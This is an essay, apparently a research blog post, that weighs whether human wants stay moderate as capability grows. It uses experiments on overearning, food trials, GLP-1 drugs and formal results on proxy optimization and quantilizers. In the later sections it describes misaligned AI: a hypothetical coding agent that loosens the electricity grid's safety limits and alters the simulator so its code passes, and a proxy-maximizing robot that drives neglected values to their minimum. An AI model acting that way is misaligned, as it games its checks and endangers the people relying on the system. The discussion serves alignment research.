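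The researchers conclude that people work until they feel tired, not until they have enough. They call this "mindless accumulation." The table compares what participants did with two simple rules they might have followed.

| How a participant decides when to stop | Chocolates at 120 noises each | Chocolates at 20 noises each |
|---|---|---|
| She earns the 4 she wants, or fewer if the noise isn't worth it | at most 4 | at most 4 |
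| She listens to 300 noises, whatever they earn her | 2.5 | 15 |
| What participants earned on average | 2.5 | 10.7 |

The high earners were between the two rules, though closer to the second. *Overearning* describes both groups as doing about the same amount of work, but the averages work out to about 300 noises for the low earners and 214 for the high earners. People did less work when it paid six times as well, but still much more than they should have, since 80 noises would have earned them the four chocolates.

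### What a reminder and a limit changed

In the second experiment, people earned jokes, and a computer then took three minutes to show them all the jokes they had earned. Anyone who earned too many could not read them before they disappeared. The best number of jokes to earn averaged 6.6. Participants who started work right away earned an average of 11.3, while those first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

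The third experiment returned to chocolates and cut the number of noises needed to earn each one further, to 10. When participants reached 12 chocolates, the computer told some of them that they could earn no more, though they could keep listening to the noise. The others could keep earning. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn't spend so much time working*, a summary of the research, gives averages of about 15 chocolates earned without the limit and 9 with it, and about 7 eaten in both groups. People with the limit heard less noise and more music and rated themselves happier, so they evidently hadn't been pressing the key for enjoyment.

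These results don't fully fit either reading. Weak planning made people immoderate here, whereas the pessimist would expect it to keep them moderate. They wanted about four chocolates but went past that number because they never stopped to think about how many they wanted. A single question that made them think ahead brought them back to roughly the amount that was best for them. The optimist was right that they wanted a moderate amount, but wrongly assumed they would act on it.

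The experiments also suggest a way to reconcile the laboratory results with the surveys. Hornsey and his colleagues told their participants to think carefully and not to answer automatically, which is much like asking people how many jokes they want before they start work. The surveys therefore measured what people want when prompted to think about it, while the chocolate experiments measured what they do without that prompt. A person who gains a great deal of power will need to act moderately whether or not anyone prompts them to think.

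### Working until tired

Someone who maximized chocolates would have had no reason to listen to the music. Working until tired is different from maximizing, and it is a good rule when productivity is low. The low earners, who needed 120 noises to earn a chocolate, got tired before they had as many chocolates as they wanted, so they lost nothing by not counting them. The rule fails only when people are productive enough to earn all they want before they get tired.

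Hsee and his colleagues speculate that the habit comes from a time when people accumulated things to survive and could hardly have had too much. The experiments can't test this. People could as easily learn the habit at school or work, and a participant who sits in front of a key for five minutes may press it because that seems to be the point of the experiment.

She may also be earning extra as a precaution. If she doesn't know whether she will want three chocolates or eight, she has a reason to earn eight, because a few more noises would bother her less than running out. That would explain some of the surplus, but not why asking people how many jokes they wanted was enough to remove most of it.

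Wherever the habit comes from, it would be dangerous in a much more capable person. Tiredness stops her only while she does the work herself. If each noise earned a chocolate, a person who stopped after 200 noises would have 200 chocolates, and if a machine pressed the key for her, nothing would stop her. She would have to give the machine an instruction, though. If she had to give a number of chocolates, she would probably say "four" or "five", but if she could also say "as many as you can", she might never think about the number.

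The findings about chocolates may not extend to wealth or power. Aubrey Daniels International, a consultancy that advises companies on managing behavior, complained that the experiment was too narrow to support such general conclusions. Hsee accepts that the results may not apply directly to real life and calls them a possibility to test in the field. People also soon have enough chocolate, and participants could not save, sell or give away what they earned. Money can be saved or given away, so someone who earns more than she can spend may have good reasons, and it is much harder to tell when she has earned too much.

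Working hours at least support the same conclusion. In the United States, output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 to 1,790 hours. Americans used the extra output to buy bigger houses and better medicine, which looks more like Easterlin's growing wants than mindless accumulation.

### The minority without limits

Fewer than a quarter of all participants chose the $100 billion. Those who did were more likely to be young and to live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence more. They were also more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group first, such as Indonesia. However, the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China fits this description but had very few of them.

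Bain reports that the answers did not vary meaningfully with education or socioeconomic status, and Bain and Bongiorno found no link between the answers and a country's economic development. This favors the optimist, because it gives no sign that ordinary increases in means make people's limited wants unlimited. But hardly anyone in such a survey has had wealth on the scale of the larger prizes.

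Wanting $100 billion isn't necessarily greedy. Quartz reports that people who chose this maximum mentioned social causes more often than the others, though both groups mostly planned to spend the money on themselves, their families and their friends. When Bain and Bongiorno asked people to rank their values, those with unlimited wants were no more concerned with helping others than the rest. They may have mentioned good causes because it's hard to think of enough personal uses for $100 billion.

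Even a small minority of this kind could determine how moderate a society is overall. Suppose 100 lottery winners can choose their prize, and 80 choose $10 million while 20 choose $100 billion. The 80 would receive $800 million in total, while the other 20 would receive $2 trillion, more than 99.9% of the money, so someone who knew only what the typical winner chose would know almost nothing about where the money went.

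Competition for power could make the imbalance worse. Suppose a fifth of people have unlimited wants and are three times as likely as anyone else to seek and win each promotion. They would make up 43% of those promoted once, 69% of those promoted twice, and 87% of those promoted three times. The real figures are unknown, because Bain and Bongiorno did not track which participants rose to power. But people who value power and success are presumably more likely to pursue them, and Hornsey's team worried that "maximisers" may already be steering science and public policy toward goals that most people don't share, such as very long lives.

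Answers at the top of the scale are as hypothetical as the rest. A student who picks $100 billion may never work long hours to get it. But the selection would operate even if most such students didn't mean their answer, because it needs only a few who did. It would matter less if a new technology gave everyone the same gain in capability at once, because nobody would have to compete for that gain.

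## Appetite, engineered food and drugs that reduce hunger

The survey answers about ideal incomes were hypothetical, but nearly everyone actually stops eating several times a day, often with food still on the table. Capability has also already grown here, because manufacturers can make food that people eat more of, and people can take drugs that weaken their appetite.

### How a meal ends

As a meal stretches the stomach, nerves in the stomach wall signal the brain. The gut releases hormones that reduce appetite, including PYY and GLP-1, while the stomach releases less ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry. These signals take time to build up, so a fast eater can eat a lot before they have much effect. They also track energy only roughly, partly because stretching depends on how bulky the food is, so fullness is only a proxy for having eaten enough.

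People also tire of the particular food they are eating, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. The food becomes less pleasant relative to foods that taste, smell or feel different. *Sensory specific satiety* describes an experiment in which people ate 60% more when a meal had four courses than when it had one. It also describes patients with amnesia who showed the effect over several meals. They are unlikely to have been reasoning about what they had already eaten, so this kind of moderation doesn't seem to require the reflection that Hsee's chocolate earners needed.

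Sensory-specific satiety complicates the optimist reading. A diner may have a firm stopping point for each of soup, chicken and cake, but every new dish adds to what she eats. Although her wants are plural, satiable and tied to context, she still eats too much if the menu is long enough.

*Savoring Satiety*, a brain-imaging paper, mentions a suggestion that the effect evolved to make people eat a varied diet. Most studies have found the effect to be as strong in people with obesity as in others, so the difference may lie in the food rather than in this part of their appetite.

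Food sellers have a reason to interfere with this effect. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* proposes that contrasting flavors, such as salt and chocolate, create "micro-variety" inside a single food and keep the eater interested. The appearance of variety may be enough, since a wider range of colors can make an assortment seem more varied and lead people to choose more of it, according to *Does food marketing need to make us fat?*

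Turner argued that no part of a person searches for whatever would trigger her values most strongly. A manufacturer can do that search for her by testing hundreds of recipes and keeping the ones that sell.

### Four weeks in a hospital ward

The best-known experiment on modern food tested ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives. Breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread are typical examples. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had ten men and ten women live in a ward of the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person ate ultra-processed and unprocessed food for two weeks each, in random order. The researchers designed the two sets of meals to match in calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt. Staff served about twice as much as each person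 needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

People ate 508 more calories a day, about a fifth more, on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed one. Yet they rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and their reports of hunger and fullness, adjusted for how much they had eaten, did not differ reliably. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and their levels of PYY, a hormone that reduces appetite, were higher after the unprocessed diet.

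Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalyzed the meals from this trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. The ultra-processed food that people ate contained 1.96 calories per gram, and the unprocessed food 1.08. Their averages let us compare what people did with two simple rules for ending a meal.

| When a person stops eating | Unprocessed meals, per day | Ultra-processed meals, per day |
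|---|---|---|
| After the same weight of food on both diets | 2.0 kg, 2,160 calories | 2.0 kg, 3,910 calories |
| After the same number of calories on both diets | 2.0 kg, 2,160 calories | 1.1 kg, 2,160 calories |
| What participants did on average | 2.0 kg, 2,160 calories | 1.3 kg, 2,490 calories |

People ate 330 extra calories at these meals, compared with the 1,750 extra they would have eaten if they had judged food only by its bulk, so their appetites corrected for about four-fifths of the difference in calorie density. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of Hall's data, also found that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

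Brunstrom and his colleagues think part of the result comes from "nutritional intelligence", meaning that people given fruit and vegetables accept fewer calories in exchange for more vitamins and minerals. This may be right, but the unprocessed meals Hall's staff served already averaged 1.06 calories per gram, almost the same as what people ate. On average, people did not choose a less calorie-dense mix of foods than they were served.

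Appetite may also have been adjusting over time. On the ultra-processed diet, people's daily intake fell by about 25 calories each day, while on the unprocessed diet it hardly changed. The gap between the diets was still 459 calories a day in the second week. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have closed in about another month, but two weeks of data are too few to tell whether it would have.

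### What the later trials changed

Critics of this research mostly accept that people ate more but dispute why. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, reviewed four trials and concluded that none could isolate the effect of processing, because the diets differed in many other ways. Ludwig (2026) concluded that the evidence does not establish that ultra-processed food causes obesity. Specialists quoted in the University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) suspect the cause is soft textures, high calorie density and a lack of fiber and protein, which can affect people regardless of how processed a food is.

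Hall's own figures support some of this. His team matched the calorie density of the meals only by counting drinks with fiber dissolved in them, and the solid ultra-processed food was about 85% denser in calories. It also contained slightly less protein, which could explain up to half of the extra calories if people eat until they have had enough protein. Louie's complaint that the diets differed in palatability is less convincing for this trial, since participants found the meals about equally pleasant.

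*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch trial in which 41 people ate two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were almost entirely ultra-processed, with the same calories per gram and similar taste ratings, but one consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on that diet, and the difference didn't fade over the two weeks. The slower diet also contained less fat, but the researchers found that this did not explain the result. So how long a food takes to chew seems to have a large effect on how much people eat, even when the degree of processing stays the same.

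*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in England that delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight adults who normally got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They were to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both of which followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost 1.05% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. They also reported that their control over cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet, but they liked its flavors less and found it less convenient. All ten people who quit during a diet period were on the minimally processed diet.

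The other two trials that Louie reviewed had conflicting results on how much people eat. In one, nine Japanese men ate about 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. In the other, a Copenhagen trial of 43 men who ate at home, calorie intake did not differ significantly between the diets, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*. The first trial was very small, and the second had no objective check on whether the men kept to their diets.

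The dispute over processing matters more for food policy than for the question of moderation. Whether the cause is processing, density or texture, how much people eat before they stop depends on features of the food that a manufacturer can change.

### Satiation that holds for familiar food

People on the ultra-processed diet in Hall's ward still became sated. The staff put out about 5,400 free calories a day, and they ate roughly 3,000. Agent B, who never has enough, would have kept eating. These people behaved like agent A with a satiation point of about 14 units instead of 12.

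A modest shift of this kind can still do a lot of harm because people eat every day. Federal surveys classed about 15% of American adults as obese in the late 1970s, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the figure at around 40% in 2024, according to CBS News. Satiation did not prevent this rise, though food is only one possible cause of it.

The pattern resembles extremal Goodhart. For most of human history, people ate mainly bulky food that took some chewing, so someone who felt full had usually eaten about enough. With soft, dense food, people have eaten more calories by the time they feel equally full. People have long eaten dense foods such as honey, nuts and animal fat, but these used to be scarce or hard to get. In Hall's trial, by contrast, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals cost $106, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. Participants didn't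 pay for their food, so the trial didn't measure any effect of the lower price on ordinary shoppers.

The fact that people reliably stop eating bread and stew is therefore weak evidence of when they would stop eating foods that nobody has invented yet. This counts against the optimist's confidence that satiation will survive greater capability. But it doesn't quite fit the pessimist's prediction either, because the food manufacturers became better at getting what they wanted, which was to sell food, while the eaters did not.

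### Drugs that weaken hunger

GLP-1 drugs give eaters some control over their appetite. GLP-1 is a gut hormone that prompts the pancreas to release insulin, slows the emptying of the stomach, and acts on parts of the brain that control appetite. The body's own GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates the hormone and lasts long enough to be injected once a week. Tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP. People on these drugs feel full sooner and think about food less.

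*Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic Care?* gives results from two trials in which some participants stopped treatment. For a person who weighed 100 kg at the start, the average results would be as follows.

| Treatment | Weight after the first phase | Weight 52 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide for 68 weeks, then nothing | 82.7 kg | 94.3 kg |
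| Tirzepatide for 36 weeks, then a placebo | 79.1 kg | 90.2 kg |
| Tirzepatide throughout | 79.1 kg | 74.7 kg |

Within a year, people who stopped taking semaglutide regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. The same article cites a study in which 53.6% of patients had stopped taking their GLP-1 drug after one year and 72.2% after two.

In *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, West, Scragg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of 9,341 people, who regained an average of 0.4 kg a month after stopping the drugs, according to HealthDay (2026). They regained weight faster than people who had finished a diet or exercise program. Most of the studies were controlled trials, as the University of Oxford (2026) notes, and regain may be slower in ordinary practice. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* reports an average regain of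 7.2% of body weight in about a year, but only about 4.2% among 7,938 patients at the Cleveland Clinic.

Many people have nevertheless tried the drugs. A Gallup poll reported in July found that 15% of American adults had used them for weight loss at some time (Witters, 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*). About 11% were taking them, up from 3% in 2024 (Semafor, 2026, *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US*). The obesity rate in Gallup's polls fell from a peak of 39.9% in 2022 to 36.4%.

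The drugs could plausibly account for that fall. Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of 30 or more. Someone with an index of 35 who lost 17% of her weight would drop to about 29. If about a third of current users had fallen below 30 in this way, that would account for the whole decline. An earlier Gallup report also found the largest falls in obesity among people aged 40 to 64, who used the drugs most, and almost no change among the youngest adults and the elderly. But Gallup relies on self-reported height and weight, and other changes in the same years could have contributed.

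### Which desire decides

Millions of people have now paid for drugs that reduce hunger, which give them a limited way to change one of their own desires. The optimist reading predicts this. Someone who cares about her health, her looks and playing with her children has several reasons to restrain an appetite that interferes with them. Taking the drug is also far from compiling all her values into a single goal, since she reduces one desire to make room for the others.

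The timing gives the optimist less support. People cared about their health and appearance throughout the decades in which obesity rose, and millions of them dieted. Those values did not keep weight down until drugs reduced hunger, and they often fail to once the prescription ends. A woman who regains 12 kg after stopping semaglutide has presumably not stopped caring about her health. She had moderate values all along but was too weak an optimizer to live by them, so more capability made her more moderate. The pessimist expects the reverse, both here and in the case where a simple question stopped people from earning too many jokes.

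How much this supports the optimist depends on whether she wanted to eat less or only to be thinner. Suppose a company sold a pill that let people eat anything without gaining weight or damaging their health. Many people who now take GLP-1 drugs would probably prefer it, because they want to be thinner and have nothing against eating a lot. Such a person's other values limit her eating only because overeating conflicts with them. The pill would remove that conflict, and then only satiation would limit how much she ate. So plural values can keep a person moderate as long as they conflict, but a sufficiently capable person may find ways to remove the conflict.

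GLP-1 drugs also let her change her mind. A weekly injection wears off, so she has to keep renewing her decision, and she can stop if she starts to miss enjoying her dinner. A permanent change would protect her better against relapse, but she couldn't undo it if it turned out to be a mistake.

Thinness itself could be the wrong goal. For someone with obesity, a lower weight usually goes with better health, so weight is a reasonable proxy for health. A woman who is 1.65 meters tall and weighs 89 kg, about the average in the English trial, has a body mass index of nearly 33. Losing 20.9% of her weight, as people did on tirzepatide, would bring her to 26. If a woman of the same height who weighed 60 kg lost the same proportion, her index would fall from 22 to 17.4, below the usual underweight threshold of 18.5. The trials of heavier people don't establish that she would lose that much. But hunger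 normally makes it hard to get too thin, and the drug reduces hunger.

Her doctor may still refuse to prescribe it, since regulators have approved it for people who are obese, or overweight with a related illness. If she gets it anyway and wanted to be thin for her health, she can stop when she reaches a healthy weight. But if she wants the lower number for its own sake, like the woman who wanted a higher number on her step counter, the drug lets her pursue it further than her hunger would have allowed.

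## Happiness, beauty and a proxy that counts only one

Someone who wants a lower number on the scales for its own sake no longer considers anything else when deciding. Neth's small example shows when this does harm.

An agent, which could be a person, a town or a machine, can produce two good things, happiness and beauty, in amounts x and y. The true utility of a situation is x + y. Happiness is easier to measure, so the agent pursues only x, the proxy. Neither amount can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that

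2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before, so it is best to split the resources evenly. That gives about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

That can be a loss or a gain, depending on the starting point. An agent that starts with 3 of each has a total of 6 and loses 1.75, while one that starts with 2 of each has a total of 4 and gains 0.25, even though it gives up all its beauty.

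The table follows an agent that starts with 3 of each and gives up beauty only when it has to.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step doesn't reduce beauty, because 3 units of each use only 16 of the 20 units of resources. Someone who saw only this step would call happiness an excellent proxy. After that, each further gain in happiness reduces beauty more steeply, and the last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces it by two units.

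### More resources or a more thorough search

The agent in the table pursues happiness more thoroughly while its resources stay the same. Adding resources has a different effect.

If the limit rises from 20 to 2,000, an agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with a total of about 10.97, up from 4.25 and higher than the 6 it may have started with. But the best possible total rises to 19.93, so the agent achieves 55% of what it could, down from 64%.

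A pessimist who says that capable people will do worse by their own standards therefore needs to say which capability they have gained. In this example, more thoroughness eventually hurts, while more resources help even a fanatic. More resources also make it more worthwhile to find out what one cares about. Neth points out that finding out can have downsides, but makes sense if they are smaller than the loss from maximizing the proxy. That loss is 2.40 when the limit is 20 and 8.97 when it is 2,000.

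The floor at zero matters a great deal. Suppose beauty could fall to −10, meaning surroundings so ugly that they make life worse. With a limit of 20, the agent would lower beauty to −10 to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and its total would be −5.7. Power may also lower the floor. For example, a selfish dictator can do more harm by imprisoning people than a selfish shopkeeper can by annoying her neighbours.

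### When neglect has to end badly

Neth took the model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the original version, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. The model assumes that the person always wants more of every attribute, the robot always seeks more of every attribute in the proxy, and increasing any attribute uses up more of a limited resource. It also assumes that small changes have small effects and that each attribute has a lowest possible level.

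Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest level. If a neglected attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise its score, so the optimization could not have converged yet.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. The robot will eventually do at least as badly as any outcome you name, provided a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, the result must eventually become either impossible with the available resources or worse than any level you set.

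Given some technical assumptions, that condition is met if returns diminish, so that each extra unit of resources spent on any attribute adds less value as the attribute grows, and the added value falls toward nothing. Neglect is especially harmful when wants never end but matter less and less, like agent B's, because the robot keeps moving resources from things that matter a lot to things that hardly matter any more.

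Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best plan is 5 of each, which totals 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, which totals 14.1. The total is the same whichever two attributes the designers choose.

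Neth has two objections to the second theorem. First, it doesn't show that things will get worse, because the neglected attribute may have a high minimum. That is why the agent that started with 2 of each came out ahead. Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. If we rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any outcomes, compactness fails, but the agent makes the same mistake.

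Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- Minimal Balance requires every best attainable outcome to keep some neglected feature above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then always falls short of the best.
- Actual Balance requires some neglected feature to be above its lowest level now, and every attainable outcome that puts it at its lowest level to be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

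An agent with 3 of each and a limit of 20 meets both conditions, because without beauty it can get at most 4.25. An agent with 2 of each meets only the first. If the limit rises to 2,000, the agent with 3 of each also fails the second condition, because it can now end up better off by giving up all its beauty.

Actual Balance seems a fair description of most people's lives. Someone with friends, reasonable health and some free time would usually be worse off if she lost any of these completely, whatever she got in return. But a large enough gain in resources could make the condition false. We also can't tell from either condition how long the damage takes, because the theorems cover only the end point of optimization, and a person may stop or die long before reaching it.

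### A proxy with a stopping point

Suppose the agent wants happiness only up to 3 units, so its proxy equals x up to 3 and stays at 3 beyond that. The first theorem no longer applies, because the agent doesn't always want more. An agent with 3 units each of happiness and beauty has the highest possible proxy score, so it has no reason to change anything. Its total stays at 6, higher than the 4.25 it would reach without the cap.

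The cap doesn't protect beauty, though. An agent with 3 units of happiness and no beauty gets the same score as one with 3 of each. If looking after beautiful things took any effort, an agent that preferred to avoid effort would neglect them.

The cap also has to be low enough. A cap at 4 would let beauty fall to 2, and a cap at 4.25 would hardly restrain the agent. A low cap makes the agent safer when resources are scarce, but it wastes a large gain in resources. When the limit is 2,000, the capped agent still reaches a total of only 6, while the uncapped agent reaches 10.97.

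Satiation can also occur in what people truly want, rather than in the proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of possible outcomes, which people and an agent each score from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Training ensures that the two sets of scores differ on only a certain share of the outcomes. The agent's values count as catastrophic if every way of optimizing them leads to the outcome people value least as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit.

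If people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong score is enough for a powerful agent to cause a disaster. In the paper's example, an agent sets two railway switches, with four possible outcomes. People score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, 0. The agent gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash 1, so if it is powerful enough, it will crash the trains.

If people do regard some outcomes as perfect, catastrophe also requires the agent to wrongly mark down every one of them. If people consider 200 of 1,000 outcomes perfect, for instance, catastrophe requires at least 201 wrong scores instead of one. People who would be completely content with many different futures can therefore tolerate far more error in whoever acts for them. But Cross and colleagues note that an agent can do badly without meeting their strict definition of catastrophe. For example,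 if a crash and a perfect outcome tie for the top score, the agent might choose either.

### Why competence does the harm

Capping the proxy would not be enough to escape the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, because the theorem allows ties among the agent's favourite outcomes. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two agents. One knows nothing about the world or about what its designer wants. The other understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what its designer wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between what these two agents would achieve.

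A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls is useless but fairly harmless, because it will fall over and lie there. Most possible outcomes may be terrible, but a clumsy agent can reach hardly any of them. A superintelligent robot with a random goal, however, might rearrange the whole world to suit that goal.

Their example of a realistic failure is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Then it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have got these changes accepted. The designers can forbid these two tricks after seeing them, but they can't list every other trick in advance.

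The theorem requires that the goal be fixed, that the values of outcomes be unrelated to each other, and that an outcome's value be unrelated to whether the agent will be able to reach it. A safe proxy is so demanding because it needs fallbacks. For the coding agent, fully describing one acceptable future might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

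Marklund and colleagues argue that letting the agent generalize within a group of similar outcomes won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. This argument is much less convincing for a person. The baker can almost always arrange for tomorrow to be much like today. If she could reach some group of outcomes with a probability of 90%, the minimum in the earlier example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.6 bits. That removes the reason to expect disaster, though it doesn't prove that three bits would keep her safe, since the theorem gives only a minimum. She would lose this advantage if a change in her own power, or in everybody else's, made an ordinary tomorrow hard to arrange.

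Goldilocks' law is their result that a poor proxy can do some good under weak optimization. This is because several plans may look equally good to an ignorant agent even though some are better, and a proxy with even a little information can tilt the agent toward the better ones. If the tilt is slight, the agent still does roughly what it would have done without the proxy, so it gets some benefit without going to extremes.

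### Choosing at random among good options

One way to build that restraint into an agent is to make it a quantilizer, a design Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those people would be likely to take in its place. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

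An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why quantilizing can work better than maximizing. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. Two are ordinary answers, each with a probability of 49%, and their true values are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true value of only 0.4, but it has a feature that inflates its proxy score. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The paper uses the example to show what stronger optimization does, but we can also use its numbers to calculate how quantilizers would perform.

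| The agent picks at random from | Chance of the worst answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| all its usual answers | 2% | 0.74 |
| the top 51% | 4% | 0.88 |
| the top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| the top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

A little selection removes the mediocre answer, but a lot of selection leaves only the worst one. We know that 51% is best here only because we know the true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of real systems cannot tell in advance where further optimization starts to make things worse.

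Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains the guarantee that quantilizers offer. An agent choosing from the top 1% never takes any action more than 100 times as often as the original distribution would. If people in its position would cause a disaster once in a million choices, it will cause one at most once in 10,000. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee when the proxy may hide harms of any size. But Carey shows that if hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits can be of any size, either plain imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee.

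Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. The maximizers all exploited flaws in their rewards. One, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers to score points forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, but on two of them they did somewhat worse than agents that only imitated people. Much of their advantage over the maximizers may therefore have come from copying sensible behaviour rather than from choosing the best of it.

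People often seem to act like quantilizers. Someone who wants a nice dinner thinks of a few restaurants she might ordinarily go to and picks one of the better ones. Her moderation then comes from weak optimization, even if her wants have no limit. This is closer to the pessimist reading, but the weakness could be deliberate.

The baker might not keep this limit as she gained power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI replies that a quantilizer may avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer because it regards doing so as bizarre. That would not stop the baker, because hiring a manager and telling him to maximize profits is ordinary.

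The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If three separate decisions are each drawn from the top 1% of actions, a particular sequence of actions could become a million times as likely as before. A person with unprecedented power also can't restrict herself to what people normally do in her position, because nobody has been in it.

### Noticing what is running short

An agent can also change its proxy as it goes along. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much value a small amount of resources would add if spent on each attribute. In their best scheme, the person keeps giving the robot a new proxy that covers only the attributes where resources would add the most and the least value. The robot moves resources from the latter to the former and leaves everything else alone. With diminishing returns, this eventually leads to the best possible outcome.

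This looks a lot like ordinary human life. A hungry person thinks about food, and a lonely one about company. Once the hungry person has eaten, food matters less to her and something else matters more. None of these contextual values covers her whole life, but together they could keep it in balance. An optimist could fairly say that the theorem about fixed proxies doesn't apply to someone like this.

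But switching between values prevents extremes only if the agent doesn't move too fast between corrections. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent that switches to beauty as soon as happiness gets ahead will settle near 3.32 of each. If it is powerful enough to reach an extreme before it can switch, it will swing between all happiness and all beauty, with a total of 4.25 at each extreme. Similarly, a person who could act a thousand times faster might ruin a friendship before she had time to feel lonely.

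Neth objects that the scheme requires us to measure every feature and how much it matters. If we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy. He suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best proxy you have, stopping when life seems to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. The agent in the first table would stop after one step, with 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. Chill optimization requires only a general sense of whether things are improving, but that can also be hard to get, because the damage may take years to appear or may have an unrelated cause.

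### Whether plural values are the whole or a part

A person with plural values can't be exactly like the agent that cares only about happiness, but she might still misjudge how much each thing matters. The table gives the totals for agents that make various mistakes.

| What the agent maximizes | Total with a limit of 20 | Total with a limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, the true utility | 6.64 | 19.93 |
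| 2x + y | 6.47 | 19.76 |
| 10x + y | 5.05 | 18.33 |
| x alone | 4.25 | 10.97 |

An agent that overrates happiness tenfold loses 1.60 at either limit, so the mistake matters proportionally less as its resources grow. The loss from ignoring beauty increases instead. This supports the optimist, because caring at least somewhat about everything protects a person as her resources grow, even if she gets the weights quite wrong. But this protection can fail. With a limit of 20, an agent that overrates happiness nineteenfold drives beauty to zero. Cross and colleagues also identify conditions under which an agent can be catastrophic even though its values respond to every attribute people care about.

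However, an agent can have many values and still lack one that matters. Suppose ten things matter equally, their costs work as before, and the limit is 100. The best total is 33.2. An agent that cares about nine of them and ignores the tenth gets 31.1, only 6% less. But that assumes the ten values add up. If the tenth were something like consciousness, without which the others are worthless, the agent would have lost everything. The argument for fragile values relies on cases like this.

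The missing values may also belong to someone else. Neth allows a feature to stand for one person's well-being. If the baker has ten wants and none of them concerns her neighbours, her values are plural, but as a proxy for the town's well-being they leave most people out. If she became powerful enough and even one of her wants had no satiation point, she would have a reason to take anything of her neighbours' that she could use. If all ten could be satisfied, she might have no reason to take more, but her neighbours would still be at risk if they got in her way.

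## Artificial agents with goals that can be satisfied

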